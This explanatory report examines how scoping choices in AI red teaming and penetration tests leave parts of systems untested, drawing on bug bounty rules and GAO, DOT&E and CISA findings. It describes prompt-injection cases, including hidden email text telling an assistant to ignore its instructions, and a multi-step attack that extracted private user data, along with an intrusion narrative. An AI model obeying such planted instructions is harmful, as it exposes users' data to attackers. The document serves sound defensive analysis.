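# How Scoping Decisions in AI Red Teaming Leave Risks Between Boundaries

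## What does the scope of a red-team exercise decide?

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find failures before real adversaries or users do. Soldiers and computer-security specialists practised it long before chatbots existed, and it is now one of the main ways developers check artificial intelligence systems for safety and security. Before the exercise begins, someone has to decide its scope, meaning which parts of the system, methods, dates and harms the test covers. The scope may be written down or assumed.

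Scope matters for AI because a product such as a chatbot contains much more than its model, the trained program that turns an input into an output. Ordinary software passes text to the model, databases hold the information it can look up, and everything runs on servers that often belong to another company. Testers who attack only one of these parts will miss flaws in the others. If one team tests the model, another tests the servers, and each assumes that the other has covered the software in between, a flaw there can reach users because neither team looked for it.

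### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems. The practice spread after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and security teams increasingly tested buildings and staff as well as computers.

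AI developers took the term "red teaming" from computer security, and its meaning narrowed. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt. Contestants tried, for example, to make a model insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem or give away a fake credit card number. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that such prompting resembles stress-testing software more than breaking into a network. A hacker might instead steal the model or copy the data it can reach through a plug-in.

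Definitions of red teaming still differ. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an authorised group that imitates an adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cyber-defence agency CISA, defines AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation of safety and security, and as one part of ordinary software testing. Read strictly, that definition would exclude companies' own testers, who have written some of the most detailed accounts of the practice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), describes the work of Microsoft's in-house team, which imitates both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

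A penetration test is a narrower exercise in which testers are authorised to break into named computer systems and report the weaknesses they find. According to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Red teams in computer security often pursue a goal instead, such as reaching a particular set of files, and test whether the defenders notice.

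### What a scope fixes

A scope usually starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack or misuse a system, with what access, and to what end. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could persuade an employee to open the vault, it gives the team personnel files. A team with lockpicks may learn a lot about the locks and nothing about the staff, which could leave the bank with a false sense of security.

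The rules of engagement are the agreement on what testers may do, to which systems, when, and when they must stop. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines them as rules that the parties settle before a test starts and that give the team authority to act without asking permission at each step. According to Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, the host organisation states the scope, the threats that matter most and the results it wants, while the red team advises from experience and stays within the agreed bounds. A tester who notices a promising server outside those bounds is therefore supposed to leave it alone.

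The scope first decides which assets testers may attack. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the British government's guidance for its digital services, recommends a scope that covers the whole system, including the place where equipment is kept and the call centre that supports an online service. In its example, an attacker persuades call-centre staff to change the email address on someone's account, then uses the "forgotten password" function to get in. A test of the website alone could miss this, because the website works as designed. The guidance also requires a supplier's explicit consent before testers examine that supplier's software, so the owner of a product cannot always put every part of it in scope.

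The team's access to the system is a separate choice. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes black-box tests, in which the team knows nothing about the system's internal workings, from white-box tests, in which it knows them well, with grey-box tests in between. The team must also choose where to enter the system, such as from the internet, an office or a data centre, and whether to test the live service, a staging copy or the developers' own machines. Results from a staging copy may differ from those on the live service. When a product relies on another company's commercial model, a black-box test of that model is generally the only option.

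The scope also limits which methods testers can use. A team testing a commercial service may have to avoid flooding it with requests because other customers depend on it. Under the Japanese guide, planners also decide how much proof they want. Testers can stop after showing that an attack might work, gather evidence that it probably would, or carry it out. As a result, one team could report a weakness as a theoretical concern while another used the same weakness to steal a file.

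The dates of a test are easy to overlook. Its results describe the system as it was at the time, so the British guidance recommends testing often, especially after major changes to the code.

The scope also decides which harms count. Sinha and colleagues observe that security teams have traditionally looked for damage to an organisation, such as financial loss. AI systems can also harm the people who use them. If a chatbot gives someone false legal advice, a team looking for harmful advice will record a failure, but a team looking for stolen data has no reason to. It also matters who causes the harm. CSET notes that a tool for tricking an office assistant into leaking confidential information will not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure with no attacker involved.

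Finally, the parties decide who may read the result. The British guidance treats test reports as sensitive and directs them to the technical team, the owner of the service and the managers who need to understand the risk. This restriction is sensible because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker, but customers may know that a test took place without knowing what it covered.

### Six layers of an email assistant

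Even for an ordinary office product, a scope has to deal with many parts. A company might have an assistant that reads its email. Employees ask it to summarise their inbox, find an old message or draft a reply, and it can send mail on their behalf. The assistant has six layers, each of which can fail in its own way.

| Layer | In the email assistant | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | The language model that reads messages and writes summaries | The model obeys an instruction hidden in a message |
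| 2. Instructions and safeguards | The standing instructions to the model, and the filters on its input and output | A filter catches forbidden words in text but misses them in a picture |
| 3. Application code and tools | The program that fetches mail, passes it to the model and sends replies | The program sends a reply without asking the employee |
| 4. Data stores and user permissions | Mailboxes, shared files, and the rules on who may read them | A trainee's search brings up the director's mail |
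| 5. Servers and cloud | The machines, networks and administrator accounts behind the service | An intruder uses a stolen administrator's key to copy stored mail |
| 6. Firmware and hardware | The processors and memory, and the low-level software built into them | An intruder takes over a machine from beneath its operating system |

These divisions help in describing tests, but attackers have no reason to keep to them. Sinha and colleagues stress that attackers look for the weakest point, whether or not it involves AI. Different firms may also own different parts of the product. The company may write the code in layer 3, rent the servers in layer 5 and reach another firm's model over the internet. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that even if that firm has tested its model well, this does not ensure that the product as a whole is secure.

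Deployment context applies to all six layers. It means the conditions of real use, including the users, instructions, connected tools, length of use and later updates. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same language model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' medical records, where a mistake is much more serious. The email assistant's deployment context could also change while its model stays the same. A company might try it with ten employees who can only read summaries, then give it to all staff and let it send mail.

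### Testing the model and testing the system

The Microsoft team uses a similar assistant to explain prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in material it reads. A scammer sends an employee an email with hidden text instructing the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show a malicious link. When the employee asks for a summary, the model reads the hidden text along with the rest of the message. The attack works because language models often struggle to separate instructions they should follow from data they should only process. An employee who clicks on the link might install malicious software or give away data.

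A model-level test examines what a model outputs for given inputs, apart from the product built on it. Here, the testers could paste the scammer's email into the model and see whether the link appears in its answer. Much of this work can run automatically. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a setup in which one model writes the attacks, the target model answers them, and a third model judges the answers. Testers can try many wordings this way, and their findings may be useful to every company that builds on the same model.

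A system-level test covers the model together with its software, tools, data, permissions and safeguards. The testers would give the assistant a mailbox of invented correspondence, send it the hostile email from outside, and observe what happens. The mail filter might stop the message, or the application might remove the link before the employee sees it. The model might also do something worse than display a link, such as search the mailbox for passwords and send them to the scammer, and the testers would learn whether anything in the product prevents it.

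The two tests can disagree in either direction. If a model falls for the hidden text, the attack may still achieve little because the application blocks unknown links and cannot send mail without approval. Faulty permissions in the application, on the other hand, can let an employee read a colleague's mail just by asking for it, even when the model resists every hostile email. Bullwinkel and colleagues report from experience that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore filters, databases and cloud resources will probably miss important weaknesses. In one of their operations, the team used prompts in less common languages to discover the names of a product's internal functions, then used a prompt injection to make the product write a script that called them. Finally, they ran the script to extract private user data, a step that a test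 limited to the model's text would not have reached.

One argument for specialist skills in AI red teaming is that many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a programmer can often repair a software bug with a small change to the code. Some specialists go further and would keep AI red teaming separate from computer security. They think AI differs so much from other software that security methods would impose the wrong structure on a young and fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reject this view. The lack of known fixes is no reason to leave the software around a model untested, and the controls in that software matter more because models are unreliable.

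A system-level test may not reach all six layers either. A team could attack the email assistant end to end, through real messages and real permissions, without testing the firmware of the machines it runs on.

### What the paperwork can prove

Suppose a company's scope statement for the assistant includes the model and its filters, excludes the cloud provider's servers, and does not mention user permissions. The testers find nothing wrong. This is some reassurance about the model and filters, but the Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that real attackers may succeed where a red team with limited time and resources has failed. The result provides no evidence about the servers. They are a documented exclusion, a part that a test's own scope statement, report or contract says was not tested. A manager who reads the statement can ask who else has checked them.

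The testers may have checked the permissions as a matter of course, or they may have assumed that the company's security department had done so. A manager cannot tell from the statement, and may not think to ask. Testers often have good reasons for leaving a part out, such as cost or the law, but an exclusion is much harder for anyone else to correct if nobody wrote it down.

The same paperwork determines how firmly anyone can blame a later failure on the scope. If intruders copy the company's mail from the excluded servers, the evidence is as strong as it can be, because the record shows that the testers did not examine the part that failed. But it does not prove that a wider test would have caught the flaw, since testers also miss flaws that are in scope.

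The case is weaker when a failure occurs in a part that tests usually leave out but there is no record of the scope. If intruders get in through a server's firmware and the company has never said what its testers examined, the testers may have skipped the firmware, or examined it and missed the flaw, or there may have been no test at all. Such an incident shows that a flaw in a part that tests usually leave out can do real damage, but not that a particular scoping decision let the damage happen.

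A laboratory demonstration is even weaker evidence about scoping, although it can show most precisely how an attack works. If researchers built a copy of the assistant, planted hidden instructions in its mailbox and got confidential messages out, they would establish that the route exists and that a test without it has a gap. Whether a criminal could follow the same route depends on how closely the copy matches a working product and how much access the researchers gave themselves at the start.

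## Why are infrastructure, firmware and deployment left out?

People usually leave parts of a system out of a test while they are agreeing on a price, a date and a list of machines. Some of their reasons are much stronger than others. The law can stop a company from ordering an attack on somebody else's servers. A shortage of time explains why testers leave some parts out, but not why they so often leave out the same ones.

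### From the client's question to the signed form

Suppose the company with the email assistant hires a firm to test it. According to PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a standard for penetration testing, the test should identify the business risk that an attack would bring. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), written by the testing firm Schellman, reports that most people, when asked for their goals, first answer that someone has requested a test report. A report on the company's website alone could satisfy that request, unless the person who made it asks what the testers covered.

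The people who run a product may have to set the scope of a test jointly with the client's own security staff. MHCLG's *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, a British ministry's internal guidance, requires teams to agree the scope and timing with the ministry's security specialists, who also help to hire an approved firm. Someone who did not build the service therefore sees the list of systems before a supplier does.

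The next step is a questionnaire. Claranet (2024), which offers penetration tests to British public bodies, asks the client to complete a scoping document before it quotes a price. This gives the client a lot of influence early on, because a supplier can hardly price a system it hasn't been told about. A client who thinks of the email assistant as a web page will probably list it as one. For complicated jobs, Claranet may hold a workshop to fill in what the form misses.

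The supplier then writes the scope document. Claranet turns the answers into a statement of work and sets the number of days. Another supplier, PTP (2026), starts with an introductory conversation and then produces the scope of works, with a technical consultant involved. An earlier PTP checklist (2024) includes questions about what could go wrong during the test, whether it should be secret, and whether all parties have authorised it. If the price is too high, the client can lower it by removing a system from the list. The final document may then describe the smaller test without recording what the client removed.

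Before work starts, the owners of any outside systems may have to give permission, and then the client signs. NCC Group's *Example authorisation form* gives the dates of the test and the internet addresses the testers will use, and warns that NCC Group has not authorised activity from any other address. A defender who sees an attack from elsewhere should treat it as real. Adding a system after the client has signed usually means reopening the agreement, and PTES gives "scope creep" its own heading among the matters to settle in advance.

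A developer that tests its own model has no outside client to negotiate with. CSET, drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, describes how companies choose testers and scenarios based on their own predictions of the model's effects. If a company does not foresee a kind of harm, it may not recruit anyone who would look for it.

### Systems the client cannot sign for

Salesforce warns in its training material on planning a penetration test that testing without permission is illegal under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even when the tester means no harm. A client can give permission for its own systems, but if another company hosts them, NCC Group makes the client responsible for obtaining any further permission. It advises clients to ask early, since a late answer can delay or cancel the test. A client with a fixed deadline may prefer to leave the system out of the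 test.

This is the strongest reason for an exclusion, because neither a bigger budget nor a better team can overcome it, but it rules out less than clients may assume. NCC Group notes that Microsoft no longer requires advance approval for penetration tests of resources on Azure, its cloud computing service, although this does not apply to Microsoft's other cloud services. If the email assistant runs on Azure, the company can probably have testers attack the virtual machines it rents. It cannot authorize tests of the physical processors, their firmware or the software that separates customers' data, because these belong to the provider and serve other customers too. It can still ask the provider who has tested them.

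Outside researchers face the same limit when they look for flaws uninvited. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises in its May 2026 bug bounty policy not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow its rules. That promise cannot bind other companies. OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT, requires people who test its connections to outside tools to obey any third party's terms of service. If a researcher tricks ChatGPT into misusing a connected calendar, the attack may cross into the calendar company's systems, which OpenAI's permission to test does not cover.

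### Breakage, budgets and skills

Testers can damage the systems they test. Anthropic does not accept reports of denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops responding, and forbids tools that generate heavy traffic. Firmware raises a similar worry because a failed change can leave a machine unable to start.

The danger is a good reason to avoid certain methods on a live service, but a weaker reason to leave out a whole component. Testers could use a spare machine or a staging copy, or stop once they have enough proof. Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to show that it exists. Google accepts some reports of lasting denial of service in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, which suggests that a company can accept reports of a dangerous weakness without inviting outsiders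 to disrupt its servers.

Time and money limit every test. CSET found that most red-team exercises examine individual models in isolation and attributed this to testers' limited time and capacity. The way suppliers sell tests also makes some parts easier to leave out than others. Sophos' *Cloud Penetration Test*, which describes a commercial service, lists AI testing as a custom extra outside the standard packages, at two weeks per objective.

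AI tools have made it easier to search for flaws, but people still have to check the results. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source software bounty program (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Automated submissions had risen sharply, and Google said that many were invalid. Anthropic may close theoretical reports from scanners or AI systems, and it requires a working demonstration of every flaw. A wider scope would bring both companies more reports to check, so the lack of reviewers is a constraint. But it does not explain why firmware or user permissions in particular should be excluded. That choice depends on what the people in charge consider most important.

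Red teams may choose what to test based on the skills they have. Someone can be excellent at getting a model to produce unwanted output without knowing how to attack a server, and vice versa.

Software tools can narrow the work further. In a survey of 23 AI red-teaming resources, CSET described Garak, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA, as built around a fixed threat model that centres on prompt injection. Such tools are convenient and can run many tests at once, but they cannot easily follow an attack that develops over a long exchange. More flexible software exists, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework, but Inspect's users have to supply their own test data and write some of their own code. A team without programmers may therefore be limited to the threats a toolmaker anticipated.

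A team can reasonably decline part of a job that requires different skills, but that doesn't justify leaving the part undone, since the client can hire a second team for it. The client then has to check that there is no gap between the two scopes, because neither team will do this unless asked.

### Uses the developer cannot foresee

A model developer also has to limit what it tests because it cannot know everything its customers will build. CSET gives the example of a criminal who uses a language model to help attack a network. How much the model helps depends on the criminal's expertise, how they use the model, and which network they choose. Testers with only the model might imitate the criminal's expertise and use of the model, but they cannot reproduce a network they have never seen.

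This argument is convincing for products that others will build later, but much less so for products the developer sells itself. A company that offers an email assistant knows the assistant will read messages from outsiders, some of them hostile.

Developers sometimes exclude a use they foresee, because they consider it the customer's responsibility. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it can edit any file in its working folder without asking each time. Other software on the computer may then run one of those files. Anthropic describes this possibility in its policy but does not treat it as a vulnerability, because the user chose to turn the mode on. Microsoft took a similar position in a bounty that ran from February to March 2026 for the workplace version of its Copilot assistant. The bounty excluded flaws in agents that users had built with an insecure design.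 It also excluded flaws in web server software that was not unique to the service.

This exclusion is partly reasonable, since a supplier cannot repair every customer's settings. But the customer has to know that securing those settings is now their job. An office manager who builds a small agent in an afternoon may not read the exclusions in a bounty programme, and has little reason to think they are in charge of security.

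### What four developers pay outsiders to find

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. Because the company publishes its rules, anyone can see which flaws it will pay for. The rules are limited evidence of what the company tests, since it may refuse to pay for a kind of flaw and still have its own staff look for it.

OpenAI divides the work among several programmes. Its Security Bug Bounty covers infrastructure and products, according to OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*. In March 2026 OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. Neither is meant for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. OpenAI handles some jailbreaks through private programmes. In July it made one of these programmes permanent, with a $50,000 reward for a "universal" jailbreak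 that defeats the programme's set of biology safety questions (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's main policy covers infrastructure and code, and a separate invitation-only programme covers attacks on its safety filters. The company announced that programme in a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Google launched a dedicated AI programme in 2025. Its *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover its cloud products, and an older programme covers its other web services. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, applies to the personal version of Copilot.

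The table compares these programmes. The Google cloud rules date from early 2025, and the others are more recent.

| Kind of flaw | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Refuses them in the public safety programme; runs private programmes for certain harms | Refuses them in the main programme; takes reports by email and has run an invitation-only programme | Refuses them in the AI programme; asks users to report them inside the product | Usually pays nothing for content problems; takes reports through its research portal |
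| Prompt injection | Accepts it if an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent, with harmful results, at least half the time | Does not mention it by name; accepts ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, though many will be duplicates | Refuses it as a content problem; accepts it when it leads to harm such as data theft | Accepts it if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker |
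| Infrastructure flaws | Sends them to the Security Bug Bounty | Accepts them; refuses physical break-ins and denial of service | Accepts them through the cloud and general programmes | Accepts many server flaws in Copilot; refuses denial of service and flaws that need physical access to hardware |
| Third-party services | Accepts harmful flaws in connectors; testers must obey the third party's terms | May pay $100 if it coordinates a fix by a third party | Excludes third-party websites from the cloud programme | Accepts flaws in outside components of Copilot; sends flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI |

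The companies mostly distinguish between what a model can be made to write and what an attacker can do to someone else. This distinction explains an apparent contradiction in Google's position on prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the problems outside the AI programme, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes a qualifying case in which planted text makes Google Home unlock a door. Google will pay for a report of an attack that unlocks a door or steals a summary of someone's email, but not for one showing only that the model followed a planted instruction.

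The rules can also send a problem from one company to another. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes Copilot give dangerous advice because of a flaw in the underlying OpenAI model. Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in that model to OpenAI. OpenAI's public safety programme does not accept jailbreaks, though it considers exceptions case by case if the researcher can show a direct path to harm and a specific remedy. The researcher can still submit the finding to Microsoft's portal as a content problem, so someone will probably receive it, but neither company has promised to pay for the work.

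Reward sizes give researchers another reason to prefer some parts of a system. After OpenAI raised its payments in November 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a base reward of up to $100,000 for exceptional critical security flaws. The public safety programme had launched with a maximum of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI has offered more for some model flaws, including the $50,000 prize for a biology jailbreak. But a researcher who studies how an agent misbehaves in ordinary office work can expect less money than one who breaks into the servers behind it.

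Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft mentions firmware in these rules. Both reject findings that depend on physical access, which rules out one common way of studying firmware. A researcher who could reach the firmware over a network would have to ask whether the finding qualified, and might first need permission from the company that owns the machine.

### What a client can check for itself

Schellman's guide shows how a reasonable assumption can shape a scope. It tells clients who use a model from an established provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that the provider is responsible for securing its own network and the points where customers' requests arrive, and that it handles data privacy "at some level". The guide advises clients to concentrate on protecting their access keys, controlling how their application displays the model's answers, and keeping logs so that misuse does not leave them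 with a large bill.

This division of labour makes sense because OpenAI is better placed than its customers to defend its own servers, and customers have no right to attack them. The guide advises clients who run a model themselves, by contrast, to check that their settings protect it from unauthorised access. It advises those who train or adapt a model to have testers examine the training data and possible leaks. The division becomes a problem if a client takes "the provider is responsible for this" to mean "someone has tested this and found it sound".

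The company with the email assistant could verify much of its own side, including whether its access keys are exposed, whether malicious links can get past its application, and whether its logs record an attack. It would depend mostly on documents to verify the provider's side.

Each flaw in the public catalogue of known software flaws has a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns these numbers to flaws in software it distributes, such as a program that customers install, but not to flaws on its own servers or to any misconfiguration. The distinction is practical, because customers must act to update an installed program, while OpenAI can repair its servers without their help. As a result, a customer who finds no server flaws in the catalogue has learned almost nothing about whether there were any.

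The bounty programmes also give customers limited help. Customers can see from the rules that outsiders have an incentive to look for certain flaws, but not how many people looked, how hard they tried, or what they reported in confidence. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until it has given written confirmation, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for its biology programme covers prompts and answers as well as findings. This secrecy is easy to defend because publishing the details could help people misuse the model, but it prevents customers from checking the results themselves.

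Schellman suggests certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a way to reassure customers. A certificate can show that a company has procedures for managing AI, but not whether testers attacked a particular server. To find that out, the customer would need at least a summary of what the provider's testers covered and when, which providers may be unwilling to share.

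### The case for narrow tests

Despite these problems, a narrow test is often the right choice. A team that has two weeks for one objective has time to try an attack, study why it failed and adapt it. If the same team had to cover all six layers of the email assistant in those two weeks, it might try only the most obvious attacks on each. The client would have more parts tested but would know less about each one.

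Narrow tests also give clearer results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* challenged vetted testers to find a single prompt that would make the model answer all five biology safety questions from a new conversation without triggering moderation. Each prompt therefore clearly succeeds or fails. Engineers can rerun a successful prompt after a repair to see whether it still works, which they could not do with a general complaint that the model seems unsafe.

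Anthropic similarly would accept only repeatable attacks that could consistently draw out a variety of harmful answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

Precise limits can even bring new problems into scope. When OpenAI opened a bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they were not discrete bugs it could fix directly, as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. Three years later, it was paying for certain prompt injections. It had described the victim and the harm, and required that the attack succeed at least half the time, so reviewers had criteria for accepting or rejecting a report.

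Narrow tests also make results easier to compare, although red teaming has not got very far with comparison. CSET suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards to see what the safeguards contribute. It also suggests measuring how much an attacker must change a prompt to get past different versions of the same model. Both ideas depend on holding most conditions fixed. In a broad test of a live product, the model, filters and connected tools might all change between attempts, and nobody could tell which change had made the attack harder.

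A narrow scope can also suit a client for less admirable reasons. A smaller test costs less and is likely to find fewer embarrassing flaws, and the client may still be able to tell customers that an independent firm tested its AI. This does not prove that any particular client chose a narrow scope for those reasons. The same scope statement could come from a manager who wanted a clean report or from one who could pay for only five days' work and picked the most dangerous component. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know which parts the client considered and rejected, and a scope statement rarely has to include that.

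A narrow test is harder to justify when people treat its result as a verdict on the whole system. CSET warns that a promise to red-team a model for safety often sounds like an assurance that the model will be safe. A biology challenge that starts from a new conversation reveals little about how a model behaves after hours of use or with access to someone's files. Results also become outdated. OpenAI set 27 July 2026 as the end of testing for GPT-5.5, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. After that date, customers still using GPT-5.5 could no longer count on the programme to find new weaknesses in it.

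Narrow scopes also work poorly for attacks that combine several small flaws. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting researchers combine vulnerabilities in one report when showing the damage requires it. Microsoft normally refuses reports of links that redirect users to another site, but accepts them if the redirect makes another flaw more severe. These exceptions help when all the flaws are in systems the researcher may test. If the second flaw is in another company's service, the researcher may have to report the first as a minor weakness and leave the serious consequence unproven.

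## What have penetration tests shown about limited scope?

Penetration testers have worked under written limits for much longer than AI red teams, and US government bodies have published detailed accounts of the results. In some, officials list both what the testers broke into and what they could not attack.

### Weapons that testers could only partly attack

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. For its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, auditors read reports of tests the military had run on selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes. The auditors do not name the weapons because the details are secret.

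The testers used mostly simple methods to attack systems that were in the later stages of development. A team of two got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up the passwords for commercial software on the internet, because nobody had changed the defaults after installing it. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to keep going. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws an enemy could use against a critical part of the mission.

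The testers had much less time than a real attacker might. Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and outside events cut one to 41 hours. A defence official reasonably told GAO that the speed of a break-in is a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy could spend months or years on it. With so little time, teams looked for the easiest way in and did not try to find all the others. A programme could therefore fix everything in a test report and still have open routes that the testers had no reason to try.

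Testers also could not attack some parts of the systems. One weapon used its contractor's corporate networks, which the team was not allowed to attack. Another team could not attack through classified networks. Several tests restricted or simulated the weapon's links to outside systems. The tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts and generally left out industrial control systems and devices that cannot connect to the internet. Most of the tests imitated attackers of low to moderate skill.

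GAO accepts that there were practical reasons for these limits. One team had to stop for safety reasons after only scanning a system, which is one of the first things an attacker would do. But GAO concludes that the Pentagon probably knows about only a fraction of the flaws in its weapons. GAO infers this from what the testers skipped. It does not claim that anyone broke in through those parts, or assume that the untested systems, whose security is unknown, are worse than the tested ones.

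In one test, a weapon satisfactorily kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could get physically close to it, such as a visitor touring a ship. The weapon would have passed if the team had attacked only from a distance.

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Some pointed to a list of security controls they had installed. Others dismissed bad results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers are not limited by the testers' deadlines and budgets, so the extra help lets a short test better approximate a long attack. The testers have the better argument, because an enemy with a year to prepare could find out much of what a programme office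 can tell testers.

A wider scope would not have solved every problem. In one case, the programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the new team used the same flaws to take control again.

GAO's auditors also limited their scope. They did not look in depth at contractors' facilities, microelectronics or industrial control systems, and they listed these exclusions near the start of their report.

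### Forbidden networks in 2025

Off-limits networks are still a problem for the Pentagon's testers. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the office that oversees operational tests of major US weapons, lists "networks or sub-systems off-limits to cyber testing" among the limitations it found, but does not give the number of tests affected. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of its 26 evaluations that year, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. These figures cover all operational and live-fire testing, including tests of how well armour survives a hit, so they do not show how often an off-limits network undermined a cyber test.

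The proportions have changed little. DOT&E found the testing adequate in 66 percent of 252 cases between fiscal years 2016 and 2023. In 2024, its reasons for marking tests down included insufficient scope and failure to test against all relevant threats, including cyberattacks. In 2025, they included differences between the system tested and the one troops received. Such differences can arise even when the scope covers every component, because testers may have an older version of each.

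DOT&E also runs a programme of cyber assessments on working military networks, which supported more than 70 events in the 2025 financial year. It observed that connections between systems magnify the risk from a flaw in any one of them. Cloud computing adds to this risk because several missions may now depend on the same infrastructure. In nine of the events, teams tested the physical security of buildings and found weaknesses at multiple sites that would let an intruder attack the computers inside. Testers working only over the internet would not have found these weaknesses.

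Military red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Stronger defences may be only part of the explanation, since DOT&E also wants those teams to have more resources. In an earlier annual report quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, the office warned that assessments without a fully realistic enemy could leave network owners with "a false sense of confidence".

The same difficulty affects the military's own hacking tools. The armed services have continued to field parts of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems for US cyber forces, without enough testing. DOT&E wants testing to expand to cover the entire architecture and the changing conditions in which it operates.

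### From a leftover program to a whole network

GAO mostly summarises its tests in a sentence or two. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a single attack step by step. An American organisation that runs critical infrastructure had asked CISA to test it. The test took about three months, and the team began with no inside knowledge.

The testers first sent deceptive emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but a security control the team had not known about stopped the files from working. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found a web server with an old, unpatched service. Someone had already left a web shell on it, a small program that lets a person run commands on a server from elsewhere, and the team used this to get in. The organisation believed the web shell was probably left over from an earlier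 programme in which outsiders looked for security flaws.

The web shell gave the testers an account with limited rights, but a careless setting let that account run some commands as an administrator. From there they could read a shared file store containing the personal folders of hundreds of users. The organisation had switched off a standard protection on the store to support several older systems. The testers collected 61 private keys, which work like passwords for servers, and a working login for the main network. Two of the accounts they obtained had full control of hundreds of servers.

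About two weeks after getting in, the testers took over a domain controller, the machine that checks users' identities across a Windows network. They could then move to any Windows machine that relied on it. They also got into several sensitive business systems and a dashboard for industrial equipment (CISA, 2024). They never found a path to the internal network the equipment was connected to.

Testing any one part alone would have made the risk look less serious. A test of the emails would have shown that an employee could be fooled but that the technical defences held. A test of the web server would have found a serious flaw on one machine. The organisation's security staff had already reported that flaw, but its leaders had given the repair a low priority. CISA says the leaders misjudged both how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. Their mistake is easier to understand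 if they were thinking only about that server, because most of the damage came from what it could reach.

The test had limits of its own. Staff who knew about the exercise chose the address ranges and the most important targets. The defenders, who did not know about it, had at one point removed the team from all but four machines, and the organisers later told them to stop interfering so that the exercise could continue. The early steps are good evidence of what a real intruder could have done, but the later ones are weaker evidence because the defenders would still have been trying to remove a real intruder.

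Strong general security does not rule out this kind of movement. CISA (2023) described a test of a large organisation with "mature" defences, in which the team moved between several distant sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. CISA also runs longer exercises without warning. According to its account, it began one against a federal agency in early 2023, partly to measure how long an intruder could stay on the network, which a team with only 41 hours cannot do.

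### What happens after the first barrier holds

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two tests that it had run at the same time with nearly identical methods. One organisation worked in government services and the other was a water utility, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The water utility's security staff stopped the first intrusion within minutes, as eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reported. The other organisation's staff received alerts but largely let the attack continue. They did not know about the breach until CISA told them afterwards, according to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*.

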